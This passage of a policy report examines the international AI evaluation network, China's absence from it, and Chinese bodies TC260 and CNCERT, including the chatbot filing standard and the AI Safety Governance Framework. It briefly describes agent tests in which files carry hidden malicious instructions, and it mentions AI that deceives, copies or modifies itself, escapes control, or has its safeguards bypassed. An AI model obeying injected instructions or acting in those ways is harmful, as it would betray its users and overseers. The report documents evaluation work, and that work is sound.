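The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, had a different problem. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but it had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless under Canadian law. The team had translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Testers elsewhere could reasonably have marked the same answer differently.

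Mandarin and Cantonese were two of the ten languages, yet no institution from mainland China or Hong Kong took part. This is probably the clearest case where China could have contributed at little risk to anyone, because the models and datasets were already public.

### Testing agents, and what differed between laboratories

In a third exercise in 2025, members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or a command line. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

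The fraud and leaks strand used 156 tasks per language. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others a harmless job involved a file containing hidden malicious instructions. The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, well below the scores in the earlier chat-based exercise, although the models and tasks were different. The judge models also did worse. One disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%.

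Two institutes tried their own changes. France's institute wrote a version of the judge model's instructions that left out the question of whether a task was malicious, since the testers already knew the answer. South Korea's institute varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception it could not explain.

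The cybersecurity strand compared laboratories more directly. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same two models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). All three started with the same set-up, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Each then changed one setting at a time.

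Most of the changes made little difference. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. A higher temperature hurt one of the models but not the other. The choice of puzzle set mattered far more than any setting, because Cybench was much harder. Doubling the token limit barely improved one model's score on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Results became steadier over the first five attempts but hardly at all after that. An institute with little money can use these findings to decide where to save.

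### What members contribute and receive

Members contribute staff, languages and tools in very unequal amounts. The table draws on the San Francisco fact sheet and the reports on the two later exercises.

| Member | Examples of its contribution |
|---|---|
| Australia | Repeated the Mandarin test; ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | Translated and analysed Cantonese; helped analyse the cybersecurity results |
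| European Union | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| France | Tested another model as an agent; rewrote the judge model's instructions |
| Japan | Repeated the Japanese test; checked the marking of English answers |
| Kenya | Marked and analysed Kiswahili; wrote ten fraud tasks |
| Singapore | Led the language exercise and the fraud and leaks strand |
| South Korea | Tested the effects of temperature and model size |
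| United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity strand; supplied a statistical method for it |
| United States | Helped to lead the pilot; supplied the version of Cybench used later |

The United States is missing from the lists of participants in the second and third exercises, although the cybersecurity strand relied on code from its institute.

In return, members get methods that others have already tested and a say in the guidance that the Network publishes. The value of this to smaller members is disputed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa, classes the language exercise as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The criticism is fair for that exercise, where Singapore made most of the technical decisions, but weaker for the exercise on agents,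 for which Kenyan experts designed tasks and the accompanying tools.

Companies grant access to unreleased models to individual institutes, so membership of the Network does not bring it. Adan and colleagues advised against extending this access to the whole Network. The information is commercially sensitive and could help a rival build more capable systems, and the Network cannot pressure companies. The Network also has no common fund. In San Francisco, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but they planned to spend it through their own programmes.

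### The consensus document and the first guidance

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points on which its members agreed, based largely on their discussions in San Diego. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they design it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
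- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly;
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them;
- give estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

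The list is useful because companies and governments often publish scores without enough detail for anyone to compare them, though a careful experimenter would do most of what is on it anyway. The point about languages reflects what the members had learned from their own exercise. The members did not say which results should worry a government or how it should respond.

They also left five questions open. Four were how to set priorities with limited resources, how much to publish when a method could help someone misuse a model, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. The fifth was whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how a measured ability could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. This is a surprisingly basic question for a group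 that began as a network of *safety* institutes to leave undecided, and it is stronger evidence of the Network's change of direction than its new name.

The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another AI research conference, as they completed their first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which is for third-party evaluators (testers who do not work for the developer). It covers how to define objectives, select benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs and find errors. It complements an American document, NIST AI 800-2.

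Three institutes took up questions from February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision their work would inform, and to begin with light tests. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive details such as datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The papers did not cover risk models or report templates. Members plan to work on further guidance next, especially on agents.

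### Why China is absent

In early 2025, DigiChina looked into China's absence and found several explanations circulating in private, but concluded that the "back story remains unclear". No government has publicly explained the absence.

China had no national institute to send in 2024, which is the simplest explanation for its absence from the network. Rivalry at home may have been one reason it had none. Elmgren and Guest describe new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai that were both seeking promotion to the national level. The Beijing body shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI", and the British institute visited it in October 2024. In July of that year, the prominent scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the network.

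But the lack of an institute cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenya and Australia joined without one. Australia was still setting one up in May 2026. China has had CnAISDA to put forward since February 2025, and the membership has not changed. China's failure to sign the Seoul Statement is no better an explanation, because Kenya had not signed it either.

Another possibility is that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners. The evidence for this is better, though still indirect. Elmgren and Guest write that China "wasn't invited" to San Francisco, and that some American officials had reportedly opposed its presence at Bletchley. The Seoul signatories had planned a network "among key partners". At the San Francisco launch, the American government announced a national security taskforce on AI, intended partly to keep adversaries from misusing American innovation. This evidence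 is more consistent with a decision to exclude China than with an oversight, but it doesn't prove that anyone made such a decision.

DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, and NIST's fact sheet mentions scientists from governments outside the Network. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had said in September 2024 that officials were still working out which scientists might come. The organisers seem to have kept China out of official membership but let its experts join technical discussions, much as at Bletchley, where Chinese officials attended some meetings but not others.

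Beijing may also have held back because it feared a refusal. Elmgren and Guest argue that it would have been embarrassing to copy a Western model in order to join a Western-led club and then be turned away. They add that China wants to lead in AI governance and would not like to be seen following Britain and the United States. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about Beijing's interests and on what observers told DigiChina in private, not on any statement from a Chinese official. It also depends on the previous explanation, since Beijing had reason to fear a refusal only if the organisers were likely to refuse. If the organisers were reluctant and Beijing was wary, China could easily have ended up outside the network without ever applying.

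### The arguments over admitting China

The case for admitting China starts with its position in the field. Adan and colleagues describe it as the most notable of the countries that develop AI close to the frontier but are outside the Network. An autonomous cyberattack or an AI-designed pathogen would cross borders, and testing practices are unlikely to become global if they leave out a major developer. Wider membership would also bring more money and staff, and perhaps warnings about problems that current members overlook. Some members already test Chinese models without China's help.

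The strongest objection is that what testers know can be sensitive. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, an evaluator has to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques for doing so can also make a model more useful to an attacker or a competitor. Adan and colleagues think members may want to withhold these techniques, along with details of how a system is built. They suggest sharing methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Companies might also disclose less to an institute if they knew it would share the results more widely.

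This objection would be a good reason to exclude Chinese officials from tests of an unreleased American model, but the Network does not run such tests jointly. The objection is weaker for the language exercise, because the Network used open-weight models and put the datasets online, where Chinese laboratories can download them.

American export controls add a legal obstacle. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, too late to explain China's absence in 2024. The academy is a member of CnAISDA and was on IAPS's shortlist of possible Chinese partners. Exporters need a licence to supply listed organisations with American goods, software or technology covered by the controls. The listing would make it risky to give the academy unpublished test code, and the American institute belongs to the department that keeps the list.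 Conversation and the exchange of published research are still possible.

Politics in Washington may be a harder obstacle to overcome than the law. Elmgren and Guest found a "frosty attitude" to engagement with China even before Donald Trump returned to office. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that American participation in the Network aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An American official would find it difficult to reconcile that aim with Chinese membership. The Network has no published voting rules, so it is unclear whether the United States could formally block China from joining, but the other members would be unlikely to admit China against American wishes.

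Several proposals would give China a role short of full membership. Adan and colleagues suggest three tiers. Core members would vote and see everything the Network shares. Associate members, possibly including China, would join working groups and see selected material. Observers would contribute expertise to particular projects, and could include Chinese individuals, university centres or organisations such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A project with a fixed end date would limit the damage if cooperation went badly.

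A narrower option is to cooperate by topic. Elmgren and Guest propose talking to CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory about how to measure whether a model helps non-experts make biological weapons, and to TC260 about standards. Biological weapons are a questionable topic because the details of those tests are among the most sensitive information an institute holds. Adan and colleagues list safer subjects: how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, the software for running evaluations, and what counts as an AI incident.

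Observer status for a technical organisation, limited to work on languages or reporting, seems the most practical of these ideas. The Network would have to share little that it does not already publish. But members would first have to agree on what an observer is, and China might regard a junior place for one of its laboratories as a slight.

### Agreements between pairs of members

While the Network worked on general methods, some of its members signed closer arrangements with each other, including Australia and Canada in March 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) allows the two countries to exchange information, carry out joint research and send each other staff, and gives them 180 days to draw up a work plan. It creates no legal obligations, provides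 no money and does not authorise either side to share classified material.

Britain and Australia followed in May, agreeing to share information on new capabilities and risks, do joint research and support the Network's work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of working "hand in hand with trusted partners" in the British announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

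Britain and Canada went further in October, when they renewed a 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for compatible security standards and regular exchanges on frontier capabilities. The two governments will also explore coordinated evaluations, and they intend to pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In September, a Canadian minister had convened a meeting of "like-minded" colleagues on AI safety.

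All three countries belong to the Five Eyes, so these agreements follow the pattern that Adan and colleagues recommended in 2024, in which the most sensitive work goes to governments that already trust each other with secrets. This leaves the Network with methods it can mostly publish. The security argument against letting Chinese experts into its discussions is therefore weaker, but China also has less to gain from joining, because the information about frontier risks that it cannot get elsewhere increasingly passes between allies.

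## CNCERT and TC260: what they do and how far it matches a safety institute

CNCERT began in 2001 as a response team for cyberattacks, and TC260 in 2002 as a committee for security standards. Both added AI to their work later, whereas Britain and the United States founded their institutes to study advanced AI. This helps explain why the Chinese bodies are stronger at writing rules and responding to incidents than at researching what the most capable models can do.

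### How TC260 works

TC260 is a technical committee under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards body. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, dates it to 15 April 2002 in its database entry *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*. SESEC (2024), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards, describes the committee as working under the leadership of the CAC and the industry ministry as well as the SAC.

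The choice of chair suggests that the CAC has the most influence of the three. Wang Jingtao, who chaired TC260 in December 2024, was also a vice-administrator of the CAC, and an earlier CAC vice minister, Wang Xiujun, chaired the committee's second term. *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, by USITO, an American technology industry group in Beijing, lists that term's seven vice-chairs, who came from the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and state offices for encryption, certification, security evaluation and secrecy. The committee grew from 48 members to 81, and four foreign companies became full members for the first time. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) hosts the secretariat and is listed first among the drafting organisations for the generative AI standard described below.

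TC260's working groups do most of the drafting. In spring 2026, at a meeting in Zhuhai, the committee launched one for AI security, WG9. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research centre, and that its 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Under drafting rules published by SESEC, only members of a TC260 working group may take part in writing a standard. Foreign companies in the group can therefore influence its drafts, but a foreign safety institute could not easily do the same.

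TC260 had published more than 400 national standards by April 2026 and was developing over 80 more. They range from encryption and identity checks to cloud computing and personal data, so AI is only a small part. Foreign businesses have long seen these standards as a commercial problem. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* counted close to 300 from 2015 onwards and warned that they could become a greater challenge than companies' existing problems with market access and intellectual property.

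### How a technical document gains force

TC260 can release a technical document on its own authority. A recommended national standard, numbered GB/T, carries more weight because the SAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issue it, but is still formally voluntary. A mandatory national standard, numbered GB, binds every company within its scope.

The rules on generative AI have gone from a technical document to a national standard. TC260 released the technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024, and a draft national standard followed in May. SAMR and the SAC issued the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

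A company that ignores a voluntary standard can still risk its place on the Chinese market. The legal obligation comes from the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which makes filing with the CAC compulsory for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) instructs providers to assess themselves against its requirements when they file, and to submit the report. The introduction to its successor, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), likewise describes the standard as supporting filing, registration, testing and evaluation.

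Broader policy documents turn into standards in a similar way. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe how this happened with the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and CNCERT published. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does with comparable NIST documents.

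TC260 has also started to write mandatory standards for AI. The first, on labelling AI-generated content, was in development in December 2024, and Sheehan and Singer report that labelling standards were in effect by October 2025. At Zhuhai, WG9 discussed two more:

- The standard for chatbots that imitate a human personality has to match a regulation that the CAC adopted in April 2026. WG9's leaders expect to publish it in April 2027.
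- The standard for AI agents, which the CAC proposed and China Mobile is drafting, covers what an agent may access, when a person must step in and how to shut it down in an emergency.

Some participants objected that nobody had settled what counts as an agent, and that binding rules could hold back an immature technology. In its exercise on agents, the Network compared ways to measure some of the same risks, while WG9 was writing obligations for manufacturers and developers. China may therefore have binding rules for agents before testers agree on how to check whether an agent meets them.

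### A chatbot's route to the market

Under the 2025 standard, a Chinese company that wants to offer the public a text chatbot built on its own model starts by checking its training data. It samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a legal category that includes political, violent and discriminatory material. After collection, it samples again, filters all the data and records where it came from.

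The company then has to write its own test. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could draw a harmful answer from the model, covering 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for instance by gender, age, belief or region;
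- five commercial violations, including breaches of copyright and trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their health, privacy and reputation;
- two failings, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, that matter for sensitive services such as medical advice.

The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The company must refresh it every month and build two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the chatbot should refuse to answer, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Without the bank of questions it should answer, a cautious company could pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that touched on politics.

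| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to the main question bank, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
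| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

These figures are nearly the same as in TC260's 2024 document, but fewer of them are now main requirements. The 2024 document required the sample sizes and all the pass marks. The 2025 standard includes only the 90% mark for answers in its main requirements. It puts the sample sizes and the marks for refusals in an appendix "for reference", which gives companies and regulators somewhat more freedom in how they test.

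TC260's 2024 document lets the company run the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If the company does it in-house, at least three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the person who checked the assessment's legality. The assessors mark each clause of the document as met, not met or not applicable, and a company that does not meet some clauses can explain why and describe how it plans to improve. Neither the 2024 document nor its successor provides for the CAC to run the assessment, though the relevant authorities can use both as a reference when judging a service.

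The company then files with the regulator at two levels. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at a Chinese firm (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), describes a "dual filing" system in which companies file their algorithms with the central CAC and their generative AI services with its provincial office. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the algorithm registry began in March 2022, before the chatbots. It first covered recommendation algorithms, whose providers had to submit a self-assessment within ten working days of starting a service. ChinaTalk found the procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing", so applicants probably have to meet more than the numbers in the standard.

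The company would have had a shorter route if it had used someone else's model that was already on file, because an application that calls such a model needs only a registration with the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on filings in September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In those two months, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates a human personality. Once our chatbot is on the market, the company has to display the model's name and filing number where users can easily see them.

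### What the test can miss

No safety institute handles anywhere near 1,245 services, and the CAC could hardly manage that number if each one needed weeks of attention from specialists. The Chinese system handles the volume by leaving most of the work to the companies. Each company writes its own questions and can mark its own answers, which is the system's main weakness as a source of knowledge about models. If one chatbot scores 92% and another 95%, nobody can tell which is safer without seeing both question banks. The Chinese standard also leaves settings such as temperature open. The Network's language exercise avoided the problem of differing questions by giving both models the same prompts.

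The pass mark also applies to the sample as a whole. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on trade secrets, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A chatbot could give away trade secrets in all ten answers and lose only one percentage point. It could give 100 harmful answers in total and still pass. That tolerance may be acceptable for a risk like age discrimination, where a single bad answer does limited damage, but it would make little sense for instructions on how to produce a pathogen.

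The list of 31 risks does not include pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control. An answer that explained how to build a weapon might fail under the headings for national security or legally prohibited content, but no heading requires testers to check whether the model contains that information. The general provisions of TC260's 2024 document advised companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The document also named malware and biological and chemical weapons as concerns. It included no tests to accompany this advice, and the 2025 standard leaves the advice out.

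The drafters probably omitted this because they did not want general advice in a standard meant for measurement, rather than because they had lost interest in extreme risks. TC260 gave these risks more space in version 2.0 of the Framework, which came out a few months after the standard. Either way, a company can meet every filing requirement without learning whether its model could help someone carry out a serious attack.

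The standard also covers only services offered to the public, so a company that uses a powerful model internally, for its own research or programming, does not have to run the test.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in the introduction to its English translation of the SAMR and SAC standard, also says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies' involvement probably made the test more practical, but it also gave them an interest in keeping it easy to pass.

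### CNCERT

CNCERT's full name is the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China. Most countries have a team of this kind. When hackers attack a bank or a power company, the team helps find out what happened, warns others who might be at risk and contacts its counterparts abroad if the attack came through computers in their countries. UNIDIR's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* dates CNCERT to August 2001 and summarises its approach as prevention, detection, prompt response and recovery.

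CNCERT also runs the China National Vulnerability Database, which collects flaws in software and equipment. Someone who finds a flaw has to tell the manufacturer in time to fix it, while keeping the details from anyone who would exploit it first. AI developers face a similar problem when a tester discovers a reliable way around a model's safeguards, and CNCERT's experience with ordinary software would be useful to them.

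CNCERT has extensive foreign contacts, at least by Chinese accounts. *The shining stars of cyberspace forging a digital future* (2022), an article in the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, credits it with partnerships with 275 organisations in 82 countries and regions, 33 memorandums of cooperation and more than 100,000 incidents handled each year. The article does not explain what counts as a partnership or an incident, so the figures show CNCERT's reach better than how much it shares. Xu Yuan, the CNCERT official who set up its international partner programme, has also been vice-chair of APCERT, a forum of response teams in the Asia-Pacific region, according to the World Internet Conference (2024), a China-based international organisation. She has worked with groups including the UN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS.

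In AI, CNCERT has mostly written guidance and given technical advice. Both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard list it second among their drafters, after CESI. It also organised the AI institutions, research institutes and companies that wrote version 2.0 of the Framework, according to the CAC's announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Asia Society names it among the technical bodies that the CAC works with to run the filing system, but doesn't describe its tasks. Some of this resembles the work of the British and American institutes, though there is much more public information about the documents CNCERT has produced than about any models it has examined.

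CNCERT's ties to the state make it an awkward partner. UNIDIR's entry describes it as a "non-governmental non-profit" centre, but it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which lists CNCERT as the operator of its website. A foreign institute that reported an unpatched flaw to CNCERT would have to assume that other parts of the Chinese government might learn of it. The same is true of techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, which are useful to an attacker for as long as they work.

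CNCERT also publicly takes part in the dispute between Beijing and Washington over hacking. In December 2024 it announced that it had dealt with attacks on a Chinese research institute and a large technology company, and blamed a suspected US intelligence agency for both. American officials also accuse China of hacking. Asia Society thinks recent revelations of Chinese cyber operations against US critical infrastructure make AI-assisted cyberattacks an especially sensitive subject for the two governments to discuss.

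Response teams can still talk to each other, since they exist partly to do so when their governments are on bad terms, but this limits what they can usefully discuss. Either side could pass on a warning that criminals are using an AI tool to attack hospitals with little risk, but would find it much harder to share test results showing how well a particular model can break into networks.

### Function by function

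| Function | TC260 | CNCERT | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Writes the test; companies or outside assessors run it | Helped to write the test; advises the CAC | Test models themselves, with the developers' consent |
| Research on dangerous capabilities | Describes the risks in guidance | Describes the risks in guidance | A central part of their work |
| Standards | Over 400 national standards, some of them mandatory | Contributes to drafts | Contribute to voluntary standards and guidance |
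| Incident handling | None | Over 100,000 cyber incidents a year, according to China Daily | Not response teams; other agencies do this |
| Foreign exchange | International standards committees | Emergency response teams | The Network and agreements with other governments |
| Legal force | Through the CAC and mandatory standards | Through the CAC | None |

China's clearest advantage over Britain and the United States is compulsory testing. A Chinese company cannot launch a public chatbot without assessing it, whereas developers can refuse UK AISI access to their models, as the disputes of autumn 2026 showed. The power to require this assessment belongs to the CAC, and neither TC260 nor CNCERT can stop a release on its own. Parliament could create a similar arrangement in Britain by keeping UK AISI as a purely technical body and giving another regulator the power to require UK AISI's tests.

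The compulsory test is also much shallower than a voluntary one by a good institute. A Chinese assessor asks a chatbot questions and counts the unacceptable answers, while UK AISI and CAISI try to find out the most a model can do. Some of their tests require classified knowledge, and even CAISI does not have all of it. According to Asia Society, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024.

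Asia Society sees no sign that China's technical institutions have comparable links with experts in cybersecurity and biosecurity, or with the police channels that could allow tests under classified conditions. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China's evaluation system for frontier risks lags behind the American one. Both assessments rely on what outsiders can see, so they could miss a Chinese government laboratory that tested models in secret. But the standard that TC260 and CNCERT wrote together contains no trace of such research, though one might expect some if either were doing it on any scale.

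TC260 matches the institutes most closely in its work on standards. IAPS shortlisted it for that reason, but advised foreign institutes to approach the individuals who had worked on AI safety, because the committee covers many other subjects. WG9 has since made those people easier to find. TC260's standards also have more practical effect than CAISI's guidance, which companies are free to ignore. A foreign institute that persuaded WG9 to adopt a better way of sampling questions might improve the testing of hundreds of chatbots.

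Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a real equivalent to CNCERT's incident handling. The closer matches are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain. The difference could matter if the official talks between China and the United States lead to a channel for reporting AI incidents. CAISI might better understand what a model had done, but CNCERT has far more practice in receiving an urgent report, checking it and passing it to the right people.

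### Foreign contacts outside the Network

Neither TC260 nor CNCERT is a member of the Network or appears among the participants in its joint tests. Some of the individual Chinese experts who joined sessions in San Francisco may have had ties to one of the two bodies, but that would not amount to institutional participation.

TC260 meets foreign specialists elsewhere. More than 30 experts from two international standards committees, one on information security and one on consumer privacy, attended TC260's meeting in Kunming in September 2025, according to SESEC. They came from countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and France. The chairs of both committees gave speeches, and the programme included a panel on AI security. In 2026 TC260 added a study group to follow international standards on cybersecurity and help China propose its own.

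Unlike the Network, these committees already include China, so no member has to decide whether to admit it. They are slower and more formal than the Network, though, and they deal with published methods instead of the results of tests on particular models. Published methods may be enough for the subjects that the Network now works on most, such as how to describe an evaluation or report uncertainty. But Asia Society observes that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community at international meetings. TC260's contacts with foreign standards experts have not changed that, partly because few of the people who attend standards meetings test frontier models.

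## The AI Safety Governance Framework: what versions 1.0 and 2.0 say

The AI Safety Governance Framework classifies the risks of AI and suggests responses. It covers pathogens and AI that escapes human control, two subjects missing from the chatbot test that TC260 and CNCERT helped to write. TC260 has released a version every September since 2024, during the government's annual cybersecurity week. The Framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

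### Three versions and their drafters

TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 under its name alone. CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0, which TC260 issued as one of its technical documents on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgments listed a broad coalition of technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

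A third version appeared on 14 September 2026. The official notice, published on the website of the state news agency Xinhua as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC among the drafters but does not mention CNCERT. CNCERT may still have contributed, since 26 organisations took part according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews.

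| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser of the drafting | TC260 | CNCERT | TC260 |
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative | Inherent; application; derivative |
| Grading of risks | Proposed, without a scale | Five levels | Appendix on grading |
| Guidance arranged by | Type of developer or user | Stage in a system's life | Stage in a system's life |
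| Main additions | None (first version) | Harm to society, open-weight models, more on catastrophic risks | AI agents, supervised trials of new products |

Geopolitechs compares the Framework to a "toolbox" and suggests that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI without issuing new binding rules. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Companies therefore have a reason to read it before TC260 turns any part of it into a standard.

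### Principles, risks, measures and guidance

Version 1.0 starts from four principles: be open to innovation but careful about safety, adjust governance quickly as risks change, combine technical and managerial measures, and cooperate across borders. By version 3.0, the framework had added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

Most of the document matches risks with responses. Inherent risks come from the technology's models and algorithms, its data and the systems it runs on. Application risks come from how people use the technology, and version 1.0 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. A table at the end links every risk to technical measures and most risks to broader governance measures. For the risk that an attacker poisons training data to distort a model's answers, for example, the table lists five technical measures,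 such as using varied data from legitimate sources, and calls for better rules on data security.

The guidance in version 1.0 addresses four groups. Developers should test their models regularly, be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, and find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", which is an unsolved research problem. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities. Government departments and operators of critical infrastructure should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Ordinary users should read the terms of service and avoid entering sensitive information. Some of the advice for users is not specific to AI and would apply to any website.

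The list of risks also reflects China's political concerns. TC260 counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software among AI's inherent risks, although such restrictions are not a property of the technology. It also lists threats to "ideological security" and "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to spread fake news and interfere in other countries. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 still lists export controls as an inherent risk, and that its appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A foreign government could agree with the Framework on cyberattacks or bioweapons and still be unable to endorse the whole list.

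### Grading and harm to society in version 2.0

The new class in version 2.0, derivative risks, covers the effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation as examples. Version 1.0 said only that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and might unsettle the social order. In version 2.0, the drafters expect "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". According to Sheehan and Singer, they also worry that people who rely on AI will become worse at learning and creating for themselves, or emotionally dependent on systems that imitate humans.

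The other large change is a scale for grading risks. Version 1.0 called for grading AI systems but did not provide a scale. Version 2.0 grades risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. It has five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A model would presumably rank much lower when it recommends films than when it helps to run a power grid.

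A model's grade will depend on how regulators combine the three factors. A very capable model that a laboratory uses only for its own research would rank high on intelligence but low on scale, yet it is the kind of model that safety institutes want to examine. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and the framework leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it. The working title of TC260's planned grading standard refers to AI *applications*, which suggests that a model's use will count for more than its abilities.

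Version 2.0 also reorganizes the guidance by the stages of a system's life, from research to daily use. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes this as a shift from "a static list of risks" to a method for governing AI throughout its life. A company that builds, sells and runs its own system no longer has to piece together advice written for three different groups.

### Weapons of mass destruction

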